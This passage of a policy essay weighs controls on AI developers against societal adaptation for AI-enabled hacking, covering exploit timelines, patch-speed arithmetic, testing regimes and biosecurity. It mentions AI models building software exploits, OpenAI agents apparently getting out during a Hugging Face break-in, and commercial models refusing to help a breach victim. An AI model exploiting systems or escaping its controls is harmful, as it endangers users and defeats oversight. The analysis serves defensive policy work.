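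The $1,000 figure understates how hard the attacks were. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the whole Firefox project, including building a realistic offline test environment. The attacks on the newest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on October 27 after the researchers reported it. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed despite another $100,000 or so of computing. Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger model might still succeed.

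Restricted models had this ability earlier. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports a test in which Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. It also built eight exploits for flaws in the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and the slowest took 5.7 hours. For comparison, Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. Anthropic published its test results in June, so Mozilla and others had more than two months' notice before a comparable open-weight model was available.

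A simple model shows what this means for repair times. Suppose a developer releases an update every R days, publishes fixes at random moments in between, and all users install each update immediately. If an attacker needs E days to build an exploit, and E is less than R, each fix exposes users for an average of

(R − E)² / (2R)

days. With an update every four weeks and exploits that take two days, the average is about 12 days. Weekly updates reduce it to 1.8 days, or 3 days if the exploit takes only 12 hours. When exploits took a month, both schedules were fast enough. Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly, but Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough. They advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to deliver them and to move them out of test versions sooner.

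Many organisations are far slower, because they have to test updates and shut down systems to install them. Poireault's magazine, Infosecurity, also reported Moody's finding that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. An organisation that takes 90 days to patch was already exposed for 60 days when exploits took 30 days to appear, and it is exposed for 88 days when they take two. The main change for such an organisation is that many more people can now attack it. Some attackers were already fast. Digital Today reports that in 2026 attackers used a flaw in the programming tool Langflow 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in another tool, Marimo, after less than 10 hours.

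A head start of four or five months is long enough to remove many old flaws, but it offers no lasting protection if updates remain slow. The software industry usually discloses a flaw 90 days after its discovery, to give developers time to fix it. A flaw that Project Glasswing found in June would have reached that deadline only after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Glasswing's most lasting benefit may be that it convinced some companies to deliver updates faster.

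### Rules and methods that spread

Testing methods developed for a few leading companies can later be used on everyone else's models. AISI built its hacking tests to keep up with the most capable models, then ran them on Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic supported the development of ExploitBench, which the British and American governments used to test Moonshot's Kimi K3. The American government published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, according to Fasano and colleagues. Once a test exists, running it on another downloadable model costs relatively little and doesn't require the developer's consent.

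Careful practices can also spread without a law. Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, a shorter version of what Anthropic had done in April. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed a model's weights for safety reasons before. Z.ai may have copied Anthropic or reached the same conclusion on its own.

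Laws spread less easily than tests, though New York and Illinois did follow California, and legislators could later extend these laws to smaller developers. But a precedent can also set a low standard, because a country that copied the state laws would let companies write most of their own commitments.

### The case for adaptation

Some researchers would put more effort into society's defences and less into controlling models. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that the cost of reproducing a capability falls so fast that stopping the capability from spreading would require ever more intrusive controls. She calls the time between a capability first appearing and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to prepare.

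*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it when it happens, or remedy the damage. For hacking, this might mean deterring criminals through prosecution, patching software, and keeping backups. The paper presents adaptation as a complement to controls on AI developers, which become less practical as the number of developers grows.

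Adaptation works regardless of whose model the attacker uses. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 400 of them with leaders' models, and one in ten succeeds, causing $1 million in damage. The yearly damage is $100 million. A rule that stopped all criminal use of leaders' models would reduce it to $60 million if none of those attackers switched to another model, and would achieve nothing if all of them switched to an equally useful one. Defences that halved the success rate would reduce the damage to $50 million whichever models the attackers used.

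In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will determine how soon its effects arrive. Project Glasswing supports their emphasis on institutions, since there were too few people to check and repair software. Their argument works less well for the break-in at Hugging Face, where good defences limited the damage but only OpenAI could have kept its agents from getting out.

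### Where the two approaches help or hinder each other

Toner's buffer starts when someone discovers what a leading model can do, so rules that require leaders to test their models and share the results make adaptation easier. A developer can also delay a model's release while defenders use it, which gives the defenders time without slowing the developer's research.

A rule that slows the leaders' research has a different effect. Suppose followers will reach a dangerous capability five months after the leaders and make it widely available, so defenders have five months to prepare. If a rule delays the leaders by two months and followers don't depend on them, the capability spreads on the same date, but defenders have only three months to prepare. If followers copy half of their progress from the leaders, they are delayed by a month, so the capability spreads a month later and defenders have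 four months. Governments that want both slower development and more time to prepare would therefore need to slow the followers too.

Safeguards on leaders' models can also hinder defenders. After commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the break-in, it ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which kept the stolen credentials in the data private. It finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Verified access for security teams could solve part of the problem if AI companies can approve a victim quickly in an emergency.

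Restricting access to a model keeps it from smaller defenders, but publishing its weights also gives it to attackers. In August Axios reported that Z.ai credited its models with finding more than 2,400 security flaws. It also reported that the security firm Dream had found open-source AI agents being used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. A public fund for software maintainers would help whether or not models stay closed, but it would compete with AI regulation for money and legislators' attention.

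### Why biology is different

Software defences can improve quickly because a programmer writes a repair once and can send it to hundreds of millions of people. Defenders can also run the attacker's model on their own code and fix what it finds. People vulnerable to a disease can't be protected as quickly. In January 2020, scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine about 11 months later, which was exceptionally fast, and producing billions of doses took longer.

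An open-weight model that followed a leader by five months would arrive well before a vaccine developed at that speed. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine partnership, aims to develop one within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even meeting that target would only just fit into a five-month warning. The target also assumes that scientists know which disease to prepare for, and a test showing that a model can help make biological weapons doesn't identify the disease.

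Some biological defences don't depend on knowing the disease. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and governments can monitor wastewater, stockpile protective equipment and improve ventilation in buildings. These measures take years, so they have to begin long before a leading developer's tests reveal a danger. Attackers are also slower in biology, because they need materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions.

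Keeping a dangerous capability from spreading is worth more in biology than in hacking, where a few months can be enough to fix the most important software. Rules on leading developers can help by requiring them to identify dangerous capabilities before release and withhold them, for instance by filtering the training data. But these measures protect the public only until a follower releases a comparable model without them.
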